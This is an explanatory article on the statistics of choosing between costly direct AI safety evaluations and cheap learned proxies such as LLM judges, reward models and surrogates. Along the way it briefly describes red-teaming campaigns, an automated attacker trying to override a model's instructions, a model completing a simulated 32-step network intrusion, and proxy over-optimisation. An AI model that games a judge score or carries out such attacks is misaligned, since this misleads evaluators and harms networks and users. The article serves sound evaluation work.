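# Choosing between costly direct safety evaluations and cheap learned proxies for tuning AI systems

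## What is tuned, how it is tested, and what a test costs

AI developers usually build many versions of a system and look for one that is both useful and safe. The versions may differ in their training data, in the standing instructions that precede each conversation, or in how readily a filter blocks a reply. To compare their safety, a developer can use a *direct evaluation*, which runs each version on the test it will eventually have to pass and lets people or observed effects decide the outcome. This can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. The developer can instead use a *learned proxy*, a model trained to estimate the test's result cheaply, though it is sometimes wrong. Engineers who optimise designs with slow physical simulations face the same choice, and much of the theory comes from them.

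A *configuration*, or candidate, is a version of the system under consideration, such as a checkpoint (the model's saved state at one point in training), a training mix, a system prompt, or a filter threshold. *Tuning* covers three activities, which have very different requirements for a test.

Sometimes the configurations already exist and the developer only has to pick one. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, treats that choice as a decision under a budget, because a benchmark may be too small to distinguish two agents. On the study's benchmark of 50 coding tasks, an agent that passes about half has a standard error of roughly seven percentage points, so a five-point gap between two agents may be due to chance.

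In other cases, such as a search over filter thresholds, the developer tests one setting, uses the result to choose the next, and repeats. In their paper on *pysamoo*, a software package for searches with expensive tests, Blank and Deb (2022) say such searches are usually limited to a few hundred evaluations instead of a few thousand.

Training on a score uses the score to update the model's weights. It needs newly scored outputs at every step, far more than people could grade. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red tries to override the model's instructions and the model learns to resist.

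### Three kinds of direct evaluation

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes campaigns in which outside domain experts probe a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document for an early reasoning model, describes a test graded by humans. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network talked freely with o1 and the older GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which. They chose which risks to explore and then rated the conversations. Automated attackers work at a larger scale, but according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, they have often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that fail.

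Developers do not repeat the tests that need people for every checkpoint. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company ran its red-teaming and two human persuasion tests on a near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations on the final model. The final model had slightly more training, but OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations from the earlier tests still applied to it.

Another kind of test lets the system act inside an artificial environment and records what happens. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that mimic real ones. One of them, "The Last Ones", models a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at it, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes, which developers use to measure and bill its use). The model finished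 the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps. The score is based on what happened in the network, so nobody has to grade a transcript, though such runs carry their own hazards. Evaluators repeat runs because results vary between attempts. Seven of these ten failed, so a single run could easily have missed that the model can complete the attack.

Trials with human participants come closest to measuring harm, because they test what people can do with the system's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a biosafety level 2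 laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, which is no significant difference.

Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of paid participant time, not counting staff, reagents or laboratory space. Repeating the trial for 200 configurations would require 30,600 novices. Even so, the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The difference between two neighbouring configurations of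 one assistant would presumably be much smaller than the difference between having a language model and having none. The available models also changed during the eight-week trial, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants received access to both.

### Published costs

Agent benchmarks have the best-documented prices. Most of them measure capability, not safety, but the cost of an agent safety test is calculated the same way, by multiplying the number of tasks by the number of repeats and the price of a run. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about 40,000 dollars, or a little under two dollars each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke that leaderboard's costs down by benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*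 (2026), a survey of evaluation prices, includes tests whose tasks take an agent many hours, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives prices for single runs on hacking problems.

| What one evaluation consists of | Cost in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one cyber task, limit of 50 million tokens | about 10 on average, under 60 at most | AISI |
| One agent through 50 airline customer-service tasks | median 22, maximum 180 | Ndzomga |
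| One agent through 50 software repairs | median 163, maximum 1,600 | Ndzomga |
| One agent through 165 general-assistance tasks (GAIA) | median 140, maximum 2,829 | Ndzomga |
| One agent replicating 20 research papers (PaperBench) | about 9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, one pass | about 40,000 | Kapoor and colleagues |
| The same with eight passes | about 320,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

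The gap between median and maximum comes largely from the choice of model and *scaffold*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and retries. Spending more does not reliably produce a better result. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that, on a web-navigation benchmark, one agent cost 1,577 dollars and solved 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost 171 dollars and solved 42 per cent.

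Repeated runs are harder to cut, especially in safety tests, where a system that behaves well only most of the time may not be good enough. The same survey cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when the agent must succeed on all eight of eight runs. Realistic tasks raise the cost further. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's. Bowley's blog post about AISI's work, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, says the best run of Claude Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" cost about 80 dollars and took about ten hours.

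A team can run out of staff or calendar time before it runs out of money. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before they built shared infrastructure, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week, and that running agents one after another could take weeks. They cut the running time to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which was a large engineering project.

An outside evaluator also depends on the developer for access. To evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, received the final checkpoint, a second "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a set-up guide and written answers to a questionnaire. Even with this access, its measurement depended heavily on how it scored the runs. A year earlier, METR had access to GPT-5 for the four weeks before release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a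 talk by a researcher at the institute, describes the same constraint of having little time to learn as much as possible about a new model. Four weeks may be enough to examine one finished system, but it is too short to compare hundreds.

### The cheap stand-ins

A *judge* is a language model or classifier that scores another model's outputs. It reads a request and a reply, or a whole transcript, often together with written grading rules, and returns a label such as "harmful" or a number. The direct results used to build a judge are human verdicts. Developers train a classifier on these verdicts, or write instructions for a general-purpose model and compare its verdicts with the human ones. Judges make errors, and they save less money than their price suggests because the outputs they score must still be generated. In PaperBench, an agent run costs about $400 per paper. Grading the result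 with a small judge model adds $66, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that a stronger judge would raise the grading cost to about $830, twice the price of the run. A judge therefore saves the most money where outputs are short and human graders are the main expense.

A *reward model* also reads a request and a reply, and returns a single number rating the reply. Developers train it on preference comparisons, in which people see two replies and mark the better one. The side-by-side ratings from the o1 red-teaming have much the same form. Developers then train the AI system to raise this score, or use the score to pick the best of several replies.

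A *surrogate model* predicts the score that a direct evaluation would give a configuration from its settings alone, such as a filter threshold and the share of refusal examples in the training mix. A developer fits the model to direct evaluations of other configurations, usually from the same search. After 30 such tests, it can predict results for the remaining candidates at almost no cost, without running them. Stork, Eiben and Bartz-Beielstein (2018), in *A new Taxonomy of Global Optimization Algorithms*, warn that its accuracy depends heavily on the type of model and the number of evaluations used to fit it.

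A *reduced test* keeps only some of the tasks. Ndzomga's version keeps those that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier attempts passed, on the reasoning that tasks nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. This removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks. The test uses the candidate's result on the remaining tasks to produce a ranking or, with a regression fitted to earlier agents, an estimate of the full score. The direct results it relies on are complete runs of those earlier agents. Each remaining task must still be run in full, so the test reduces the cost by a factor of two or three, whereas a surrogate can reduce it by a factor of thousands.

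### How direct a direct evaluation is

Stork and colleagues describe engineering problems in three layers. The bottom layer is the real process, which may require building a prototype or running a dangerous experiment. The middle layer is a simulation that may take minutes or weeks to compute, and the top layer is a surrogate fitted to data. Each layer takes fewer resources to evaluate than the one below it but has lower *fidelity*, meaning that it reproduces the real process less closely.

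Safety testing has the same layers. Deployment is the real process, and a direct evaluation only samples its conditions. OpenAI's production benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra use conversations representative of difficult cases from real traffic, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The laboratory trial was realistic, but it left out buying materials and simplified the cloning task. A token limit can also lower fidelity. AISI found that about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt, so a test with the lower limit would have understated the danger. "Direct" here means the most faithful test that the developer is prepared to treat as the standard.

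### Symbols and a running example

The *true score* of configuration *x*, written *f*(*x*), is the average result *x* would get if the developer could repeat the direct evaluation indefinitely. Higher scores are safer. The *proxy score* is *g*(*x*). The correlation between *f* and *g* across the candidates is ρ, which is 1 when the two scores have an exact increasing linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Because ρ depends on the candidates as well as the proxy, a judge that easily separates a reckless assistant from a careful one may have a low ρ among fifty careful ones. One direct evaluation costs *C* and one proxy evaluation costs *c*.

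Tuning puts *optimisation pressure* on whichever score guides it. When developers choose among candidates, they measure this pressure by the number of candidates compared. When they train a model, they usually measure it by *KL divergence*, which is how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's, expressed in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). A *Goodhart effect* occurs when pressure on *g* weakens or reverses its link with *f*, and *over-optimisation* is when *g* keeps rising while *f* falls. To study these effects, experimenters treat some score as the truth and call it the *gold reward*. It often comes from a larger model rather than from people. To catch the problem in practice, developers need a *held-out evaluation*, a test they keep out of training and selection so that its result stays informative.

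Suppose a developer has 200 configurations of an assistant and a budget of 60,000 dollars. A direct evaluation, in which people attack one configuration and grade its replies, costs 2,000 dollars. A judge evaluation costs 10 dollars, including the replies that the judge reads. These figures are invented, but 2,000 dollars is plausible because it lies between the roughly 800 dollars that Ndzomga gives for one agent on a suite of seven benchmarks and the 9,500 dollars for PaperBench. The ratio of *C* to *c*, 200 to 1, assumes short replies and would be far too high for long agent runs.

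Directly evaluating all 200 configurations would cost 400,000 dollars, more than six times the budget. The developer can afford 30 direct evaluations, which would leave 170 configurations untested. Alternatively, the developer can have the judge score all 200 for 2,000 dollars, the price of one direct evaluation, and still afford 29 direct evaluations.

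## How accurate and how cheap a proxy must be to earn its place

A judge that scores all 200 configurations can be very good at finding the safest one but nearly useless for producing a trustworthy failure rate for a single configuration, which a developer might want to publish before release. The judge's value therefore has to be calculated separately for each task.

### Estimating one configuration's failure rate

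Suppose that a direct evaluation in the running example consists of 400 attacks, each costing five dollars to make and grade, and that the judge scores a reply for 2.5 cents. If the configuration really fails 5 per cent of the time, 400 human verdicts estimate that rate with a standard error of 1.09 percentage points. The same 2,000 dollars would pay for 80,000 judge verdicts, which would remove almost all of the sampling error but none of the judge's bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this dilemma, in which a few human labels alone give a high-variance answer and judge labels alone give a biased one.

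The bias can be large. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine-translation systems using human and automatic scores. When it used only a language-model-based metric, without human scores, the 95 per cent confidence intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference between systems only about 30 per cent of the time.

The way out is to use the judge for precision and the people for correctness. People grade *n* replies. The judge scores those *n* and many more, *m* in all. Write *H* for the human verdict on a reply (1 if harmful, 0 if not) and *J* for the judge's. The two-source estimate is

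estimate = mean of *H* over *n* replies + λ × (mean of *J* over *m* replies − mean of *J* over *n* replies)

The bracket corrects for luck in the small sample. If the judge finds a lower failure rate among the *n* graded replies than among all *m*, the graded sample was probably easy, and the estimate moves up. The bracket averages zero over repeated samples, however biased the judge is, so it adds no bias to the estimate. This holds only if both sets of replies come from the same source. If experts write the graded attacks and a script writes the rest, the bracket also includes the difference between expert and scripted attacks.

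The weight λ decides how far to trust the judge. Let *r* be the correlation between *H* and *J* across the replies of one configuration. It is a different quantity from ρ, the correlation of scores across configurations. With σ for the standard deviations, the variance of the estimate is

σ_H²/*n* + (1/*n* − 1/*m*)(λ²σ_J² − 2λ*r*σ_Hσ_J)

which is smallest at λ = *r*σ_H/σ_J, where it equals σ_H²[(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*m*]. Human grading has to cover the share of the variation that the judge cannot predict, 1 − *r*², and cheap scores cover the rest.

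It remains to divide the budget. Let *w* be the price of a proxy score divided by the price of a direct one. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, solved this problem for engineering simulations with any number of cheap models. With one cheap model, the best plan has *m*/*n* = *r*/√(*w*(1 − *r*²)), and the variance relative to spending the whole budget on direct tests is

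(√(1 − *r*²) + *r*√*w*)²

The proxy helps when this is below 1. Moving *r*√*w* to the other side and squaring gives the break-even rule that *r* must exceed 2√*w*/(1 + *w*).

In the running example *w* is 0.005 and the threshold is about 0.14, so even a poor judge is worth using. Real price ratios can be this low. *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives*, in Nautilus, cites a behavioural study in which language models standing in for participants cost 2,125 dollars, against an estimated 375,000 for people, which makes *w* about 0.006 and the threshold 0.15. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) recommends using such stand-ins in this way, as possibly informative observations alongside human subjects, who remain the standard.

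A proxy is less worthwhile for long agent runs because it saves only the cost of grading. If expert grading cost about $1,460 per paper, then at PaperBench's prices for a run and a small judge, *w* would be 0.25 and the threshold would rise to 0.8.

| Correlation *r* | Variance relative to direct testing, *w* = 0.005 | Variance relative to direct testing, *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.25 |
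| 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

A proxy can clear the threshold and still save little. At *r* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.005, the best way to spend 2,000 dollars is on about 380 human verdicts and 4,030 judge verdicts, which lowers the standard error from 1.09 percentage points to 0.92.

Even a perfect proxy cannot reduce the variance ratio below *w*, so past a certain accuracy only lowering *w* helps. In one test problem, Peherstorfer and colleagues estimated the average bending of a damaged plate, using a full simulation that takes 0.41 seconds. Their most accurate surrogate has a correlation of 0.99999998 with the simulation and takes five milliseconds. A cruder one, a support vector machine (a standard regression method), has a correlation of 0.9976 and takes 1.5 microseconds. When each is put into the formula separately, the accurate surrogate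 cuts the variance by a factor of about 80 and the crude one by about 190. Judges of language models are far less accurate than either surrogate, and their accuracy is usually the limiting factor.

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians have called this method a control variate for decades. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) describes itself as the first to apply it to language evaluation, and its results were discouraging. On news summaries, adding the automatic metrics of the time made each human judgment worth between 1.03 and 1.16 judgments used alone. By the formula above, 1.16 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.37.

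Interest revived once language models could grade text. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave a general method for computing valid confidence intervals from a small labelled sample and many machine predictions, with no assumptions about the predicting model. For an average, its estimator is the one above with λ fixed at 1. If human and judge scores have the same spread and judge scores are free, the variance is 2(1 − *r*) times the variance from using human labels alone, so any judge with *r* below 0.5 makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) instead estimates the best λ from the data, and this λ shrinks towards zero when the predictions are poor.

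*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for planning how many human labels the method needs. When proxy scores are plentiful, the number needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about *r*², where *r* is the correlation between proxy scores and human labels. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels. The paper also shows that for yes-or-no labels, no other unbiased method can estimate an average more precisely in large samples.

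For such verdicts, Chen and colleagues calculate *r* from the failure rate, the judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful replies it flags) and its specificity (the share of harmless replies it passes). The failure rate strongly affects *r*, as data from a real judge illustrate. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports an audit of 1,050 prompt-reply pairs. One annotator marked 161 as harmful, the judge, a Gemini model, marked 163, and the two agreed on 95.43 per cent. Those totals imply that both flagged 138 pairs, the judge alone flagged 25 and the annotator alone flagged 23. The judge's sensitivity is then 86 per cent and its specificity 97 per cent. The table shows how useful this judge would be if both stayed constant while failures became rarer.

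| Failure rate | Correlation *r* | Human labels saved, with free judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent (the audited pairs) | 0.82 | 68 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.71 | 50 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.44 | 19 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.16 | 2 per cent |

As failures become rare, false alarms far outnumber true ones. At one failure in a thousand, the judge flags about 28 harmless replies for every actual failure, and its correlation is barely above the break-even point of 0.14. The lower rows apply to a well-behaved assistant. Harmful replies were rare in the full collection too, with the worst model family averaging 5.55 per cent. A 95 per cent agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how much human work a judge can save.

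*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier: LLM as Judge won't beat twice the data* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a general version of this limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can save more than half the labels. An assistant that fails in 1 per cent of conversations is 99 per cent accurate, so a judge would have to err in fewer than 1 per cent of its verdicts before it could save more than half. The audited judge differed from the annotator in almost 5 per cent. In the paper's experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

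Choosing which replies people grade can recover some of the loss. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a reply to the expensive rater more often when the cheap one is likely to be wrong, then reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. The method needed about 40 per cent of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in the Chatbot Arena data, but the expensive rater there was itself a language model, polled ten times per comparison. On a question-answering task with human labels, choosing the replies gave little advantage over drawing them at random, because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty did not vary much. The paper's cut-off for using a proxy is also looser than the one above, about 0.45 instead of 0.8 at *w* = 0.25 for a properly rescaled proxy, because it assumes that the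 cheap rating has already been bought for every item. The stricter figure applies to a developer who can skip the judge altogether.

A developer comparing two configurations needs the difference between their failure rates. Gao and colleagues show that the saving is then the squared correlation between the human and automatic *differences*, taken prompt by prompt. Both systems should answer the same prompts, because on six translation datasets, giving them different prompts raised the variance of the combined estimate by between 11 and 167 per cent on average. The combined intervals covered the true value close to 95 per cent of the time, even with the metric whose intervals had covered it only 30 per cent of the time when used alone.

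These guarantees weaken in small samples, because the developer must estimate λ from the same few labels. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test could then raise too many false alarms, and they offer a safer permutation test, which reshuffles the signs of the observed differences. Rare failures make the problem worse, because thirty human verdicts on a configuration that fails 5 per cent of the time contain one or two failures, far too few to tell how well the judge detects them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead models the judge's mistakes explicitly, building limits on its error rates into the estimate.

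### Picking the best of many

A developer who only wants the safest configuration does not need an unbiased estimate. If the judge overstates every failure rate by three points, the ranking is unchanged. The relevant measure here is ρ, the correlation across configurations.

The gain from choosing a configuration is the number of standard deviations by which its true score beats the average. If true scores follow a normal distribution and direct tests are exact, choosing the best of the 30 configurations that the budget covers gives an average gain of 2.04 standard deviations.

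The best proxy score among the 200 configurations is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, but only a fraction ρ of that advantage carries over to the true score, so the gain is 2.75ρ. Choosing by proxy alone therefore does as well as 30 direct tests when ρ is about 0.74, and it costs 2,000 dollars. If the configurations fail 5 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, 30 direct tests would find one that fails about 1.9 per cent of the time, while a proxy with ρ = 0.6 would find one that fails about 2.5 per cent of the time.

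Making the proxy cheaper helps much less here than it does in estimation. *The random analyst* (2026), a theoretical paper on searching through many analyses, gives the effect of selecting on a proxy as the correlation multiplied by a term that grows very slowly, like √(2 log *L*), where *L* is the number of candidates. If the developer could generate 6,000 configurations and spend the whole budget on judging them, the break-even correlation would fall only from 0.74 to about 0.55. With *w* = 0.25, the budget would cover proxy scores for 120 configurations, and the break-even correlation would be about 0.79.

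### Where the correlation across configurations comes from

The correlation *r* within one configuration predicts ρ poorly. If the audited judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every configuration, the share of replies it flags rises linearly with the true failure rate. Given enough replies, ρ would then approach 1 even at failure rates where *r* is below 0.5, because false alarms would add the same amount to every configuration's score.

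Sampling error lowers ρ. With 400 judged replies per configuration, and failure rates spread as in the example, ρ is about 0.70. Judging ten times as many replies would raise it to about 0.95, but would cost 100 dollars per configuration instead of 10. The judge's errors may also differ between configurations, which lowers ρ further. For example, one system prompt may produce long, cautious replies that cause more false alarms than another prompt's short replies. If the false-alarm rate varies between configurations with a standard deviation of one percentage point, ρ falls to about 0.62 with 400 replies and cannot exceed about 0.79 however many replies are judged.

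More judging helps only up to a point. After that, the developer needs a judge whose errors vary less between configurations. A judge's average agreement with people may not show how much its errors vary.

### Screening first, then testing directly

The developer can use both methods by scoring all 200 configurations with the proxy, then spending the rest of the budget on direct tests of the 29 with the best scores. The developer then chooses among those 29 based on the direct results.

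The expected gain has no simple formula, so the last column of the table gives an approximation, calculated by numerical integration. It fixes the survival cut-off at the typical value of the 30th-best proxy score, 1.05 standard deviations above the mean, and treats the survivors as 29 independent draws from above that cut-off. For comparison, the expected gain from 30 direct tests without a proxy is 2.04.

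| Correlation ρ | Gain from the proxy alone | Gain from screening, then 29 direct tests |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.82 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 2.42 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.47 | 2.75 |

At ρ = 0.6, combining the proxy with direct tests gains 2.67, close to the 2.75 that exact tests of all 200 configurations would achieve for 400,000 dollars. The proxy only has to get a very good configuration into the top 29, which is much easier than ranking it first. Even a proxy with ρ = 0.3, too inaccurate to choose a configuration on its own, improves the result more than raising the number of direct tests from 30 to 60 would.

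Screening with a useless proxy (ρ = 0) lowers the gain by only about 0.01, because the direct tests are run on a random 29 candidates instead of a random 30. So if the direct tests determine the final choice, a developer does not need strong evidence that a judge is accurate before using it to screen.

A negatively correlated proxy can be worse than no proxy. Suppose the judge rewards polite, confident replies, and the configurations most willing to help with dangerous requests are also the most polite. At ρ = −0.3, the survivors are worse than average before direct testing. The tests still find the best of them, but the gain falls to 1.48. In the example, the chosen configuration would fail about 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.9 per cent without the judge. The survivors' direct results may not reveal the problem, because the better configurations were never tested.

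Estimation avoids this danger. Gao and colleagues point out that a metric that correlates negatively with human judgment can still save labels, because the human labels show the sign of the correlation, and λ becomes negative and reverses the signal. A developer who uses a proxy to screen configurations has to assume the sign unless some of the direct tests go to configurations chosen at random.

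### What the selection figures assume

Direct tests have sampling error, which the arithmetic for picking the best configuration ignores. With 400 attacks, the standard error is 1.09 points, not much smaller than the 1.5-point spread between configurations. The direct result then has a correlation of only about 0.81 with the true failure rate, and the gain from 30 direct tests falls from 2.04 to about 1.65. The proxy alone gains as much at ρ = 0.6, for a thirtieth of the money. The gain from screening followed by direct tests also falls, to roughly 2.2, but is still the largest.

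Noise also makes the selected configuration look safer than it is. The best of 30 tested configurations would show a failure rate of about 1.2 per cent, while its true rate would be about 2.5 per cent, because it was selected partly by luck. A developer who wants to publish the failure rate needs a fresh test of that configuration, which brings back the estimation problem.

When both stages are noisy, adding a second stage does not always help. *Dynamic screening* (2022) proves that if the share of candidates to be kept is small enough, a single stage beats any two-stage procedure in which each stage removes a meaningful share. Two stages do better when the aim is only to discard a few of the worst candidates. The theorem does not show that one in 200 is small enough, and two stages still do better in the example above. But it is a reason to make the final tests precise, even if that means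 testing fewer survivors.

Another assumption is that the proxy is equally reliable for every kind of candidate. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies two-stage selection in which, as here, a noisy first stage screens candidates and true quality decides the final choice. When scores vary more for one group than for another, a small selection takes too many candidates from the more variable group. If a judge's scores were much noisier for one family of system prompts, it would fill the 29 places with prompts from that family that happened to score too high. The paper shows that limiting this imbalance improves the quality of the final choice when the first stage keeps few enough candidates. A developer could limit it by giving each family a share of the places.

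The normal distribution is convenient but often wrong for failure rates, which cannot fall below zero. If most configurations fail about 1 per cent of the time and a few fail 10 per cent, the best is hardly better than the typical one, and choosing mostly helps to avoid the bad ones. The candidates are also rarely independent. Two hundred settings of the same filter include many near-duplicates, so the best of them will beat the typical one by less than the best of 200 unrelated systems would.

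All the figures also assume that ρ is the same among the top-scoring candidates as in the whole field, although selecting for a high proxy score favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. The estimate of ρ may also come from very few direct tests. With 30 tests, a measured correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 0.8. Choosing by the proxy alone is clearly worse than 30 exact direct tests at the low end of that interval and slightly better at the high end. Screening with the proxy is better than direct testing alone across the whole interval.

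## Learned surrogates in expensive engineering simulations

Engineers who design a wing or a gas filter usually start with only a slow simulator and an enormous number of possible designs. They fit a surrogate model to the first few simulations and use it to choose which design to simulate next. The screening calculation, by contrast, started with 200 finished configurations and a ready-made judge.

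Bliek, Guijt and colleagues (2021), in *EXPObench*, describe this method as a loop. After simulating some randomly chosen designs, the search repeats three steps:

1. *Evaluate.* Run the simulation on the current design and record the result, which may be noisy.
2. *Fit.* Add the result to the data and refit the surrogate.
3. *Choose.* Pick the next design with an *acquisition function*, a rule that weighs designs with good predicted results against designs whose results are still uncertain.

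The loop stops when the budget runs out, and the engineer keeps the best design simulated. The most common version is *Bayesian optimisation*, in which the surrogate is a probabilistic model, usually a Gaussian process.

### Choosing the next test

Suppose a developer is tuning one filter threshold between 0 and 1. The direct evaluation mixes harmful requests, which the filter should block, with harmless ones, which it should let through. The score is the percentage the filter handles correctly. The developer has tested thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6, which scored 78 and 86.

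A *Gaussian process* treats the scores at all thresholds as jointly normal, with similar scores at nearby thresholds. It needs an expected score before any test (here 80), a standard deviation (5), and a rule for how fast the correlation between two thresholds fades with the distance *d* between them, here exp(−12.5*d*²). Thresholds 0.2 apart then have a correlation of 0.61, and thresholds 0.4 apart a correlation of 0.14. For an untested threshold, the predicted score μ and its variance σ² are

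μ = 80 + *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹(*y* − 80)

σ² = 25(1 − *k*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*k*)

where *y* lists the scores so far, *K* holds the correlations among the tested thresholds, and *k* holds the correlations between the new threshold and the tested ones. Close to a tested threshold, the prediction approaches the known score and the variance approaches zero. Far from all of them, the prediction returns to 80 and the standard deviation to 5.

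A common acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a new test would beat the best score so far, *b*, counting a worse result as zero. It equals (μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density functions.

| Threshold | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement on 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
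| 0.4 | 82.1 | 3.0 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 86.0 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 83.8 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 80.9 | 5.0 | 0.38 |

Of these four, the developer should test 0.8 next, although its predicted score is two points lower than 0.65's. A threshold of 0.65 has a 49 per cent chance of beating 86, but by only about one point when it does. A threshold of 0.8 has a 29 per cent chance, but would beat 86 by an average of about two and a half points when it does. If 0.8 scored only 80, the predictions around it would fall and the search would move back towards 0.6.

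The calculation depends on the standard deviations as much as on the predictions, so the surrogate has to estimate its own uncertainty well. *mlr3mbo* (2026), a paper on a software package for Bayesian optimisation, recommends Gaussian processes when all settings are numerical, partly because their uncertainty estimates are often better when data are scarce. Random forests, which average many decision trees, are an alternative when some settings are categories, such as a choice among five system prompts. The time to fit a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of results. This time is negligible for 30 results, but *Frugal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) found that fitting often becomes the main bottleneck in long searches where each evaluation is quick.

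### Six algorithms on four problems

Researchers mostly test surrogate methods on artificial functions that a computer evaluates instantly. Bliek and colleagues instead compared six surrogate algorithms and random search on four problems that involve real simulations or model training. Random search tries designs at random and keeps the best, so any useful surrogate should beat it.

The six methods differ mainly in their surrogate. Bayesian optimisation used a Gaussian process, SMAC a random forest, and HyperOpt a Parzen estimator, which models where good and bad results tend to lie. Bliek and colleagues developed the other three themselves. DONE used a sum of random waves, while IDONE and MVRSM used piecewise linear functions. On each problem, all six methods began with the same number of random designs: 20 for the wind farm and the pipe, 24 for the gas filter and 300 for the hyperparameter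 problem. Each search was repeated five to ten times.

| Problem | What the search sets | Time per evaluation | Leading group | No better than random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm: most power | Positions of five turbines (10 numbers) | 15 s | SMAC, MVRSM, DONE | Bayesian optimisation |
| Pipe: least pressure loss | Five points on the pipe wall (10 numbers) | 2 to 60 s | SMAC, HyperOpt, MVRSM | DONE |
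| Gas filter: best gas flow | 49 slots with eight options each | 28 s | Bayesian optimisation, MVRSM, SMAC | IDONE |
| Hyperparameters: most accurate classifier | 135 settings, mostly categories | up to 8 s | SMAC, HyperOpt | Bayesian optimisation, DONE |

These results contradict the usual advice about which surrogate suits which problem. Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes, which is usually recommended for problems with a few continuous settings, did no better than random search on the wind farm, where every other surrogate method beat it. On the gas filter, with 49 categorical settings, it had the best average, although its lead over MVRSM and SMAC was not statistically significant. It handled the categories crudely, treating them as numbers and rounding. Bliek and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that a different correlation rule might have improved Bayesian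 optimisation's result on the wind farm.

DONE failed on the pipe for a different reason. It kept proposing shapes that broke the geometric constraints, even though it had found valid shapes early on and each violation received a poor score.

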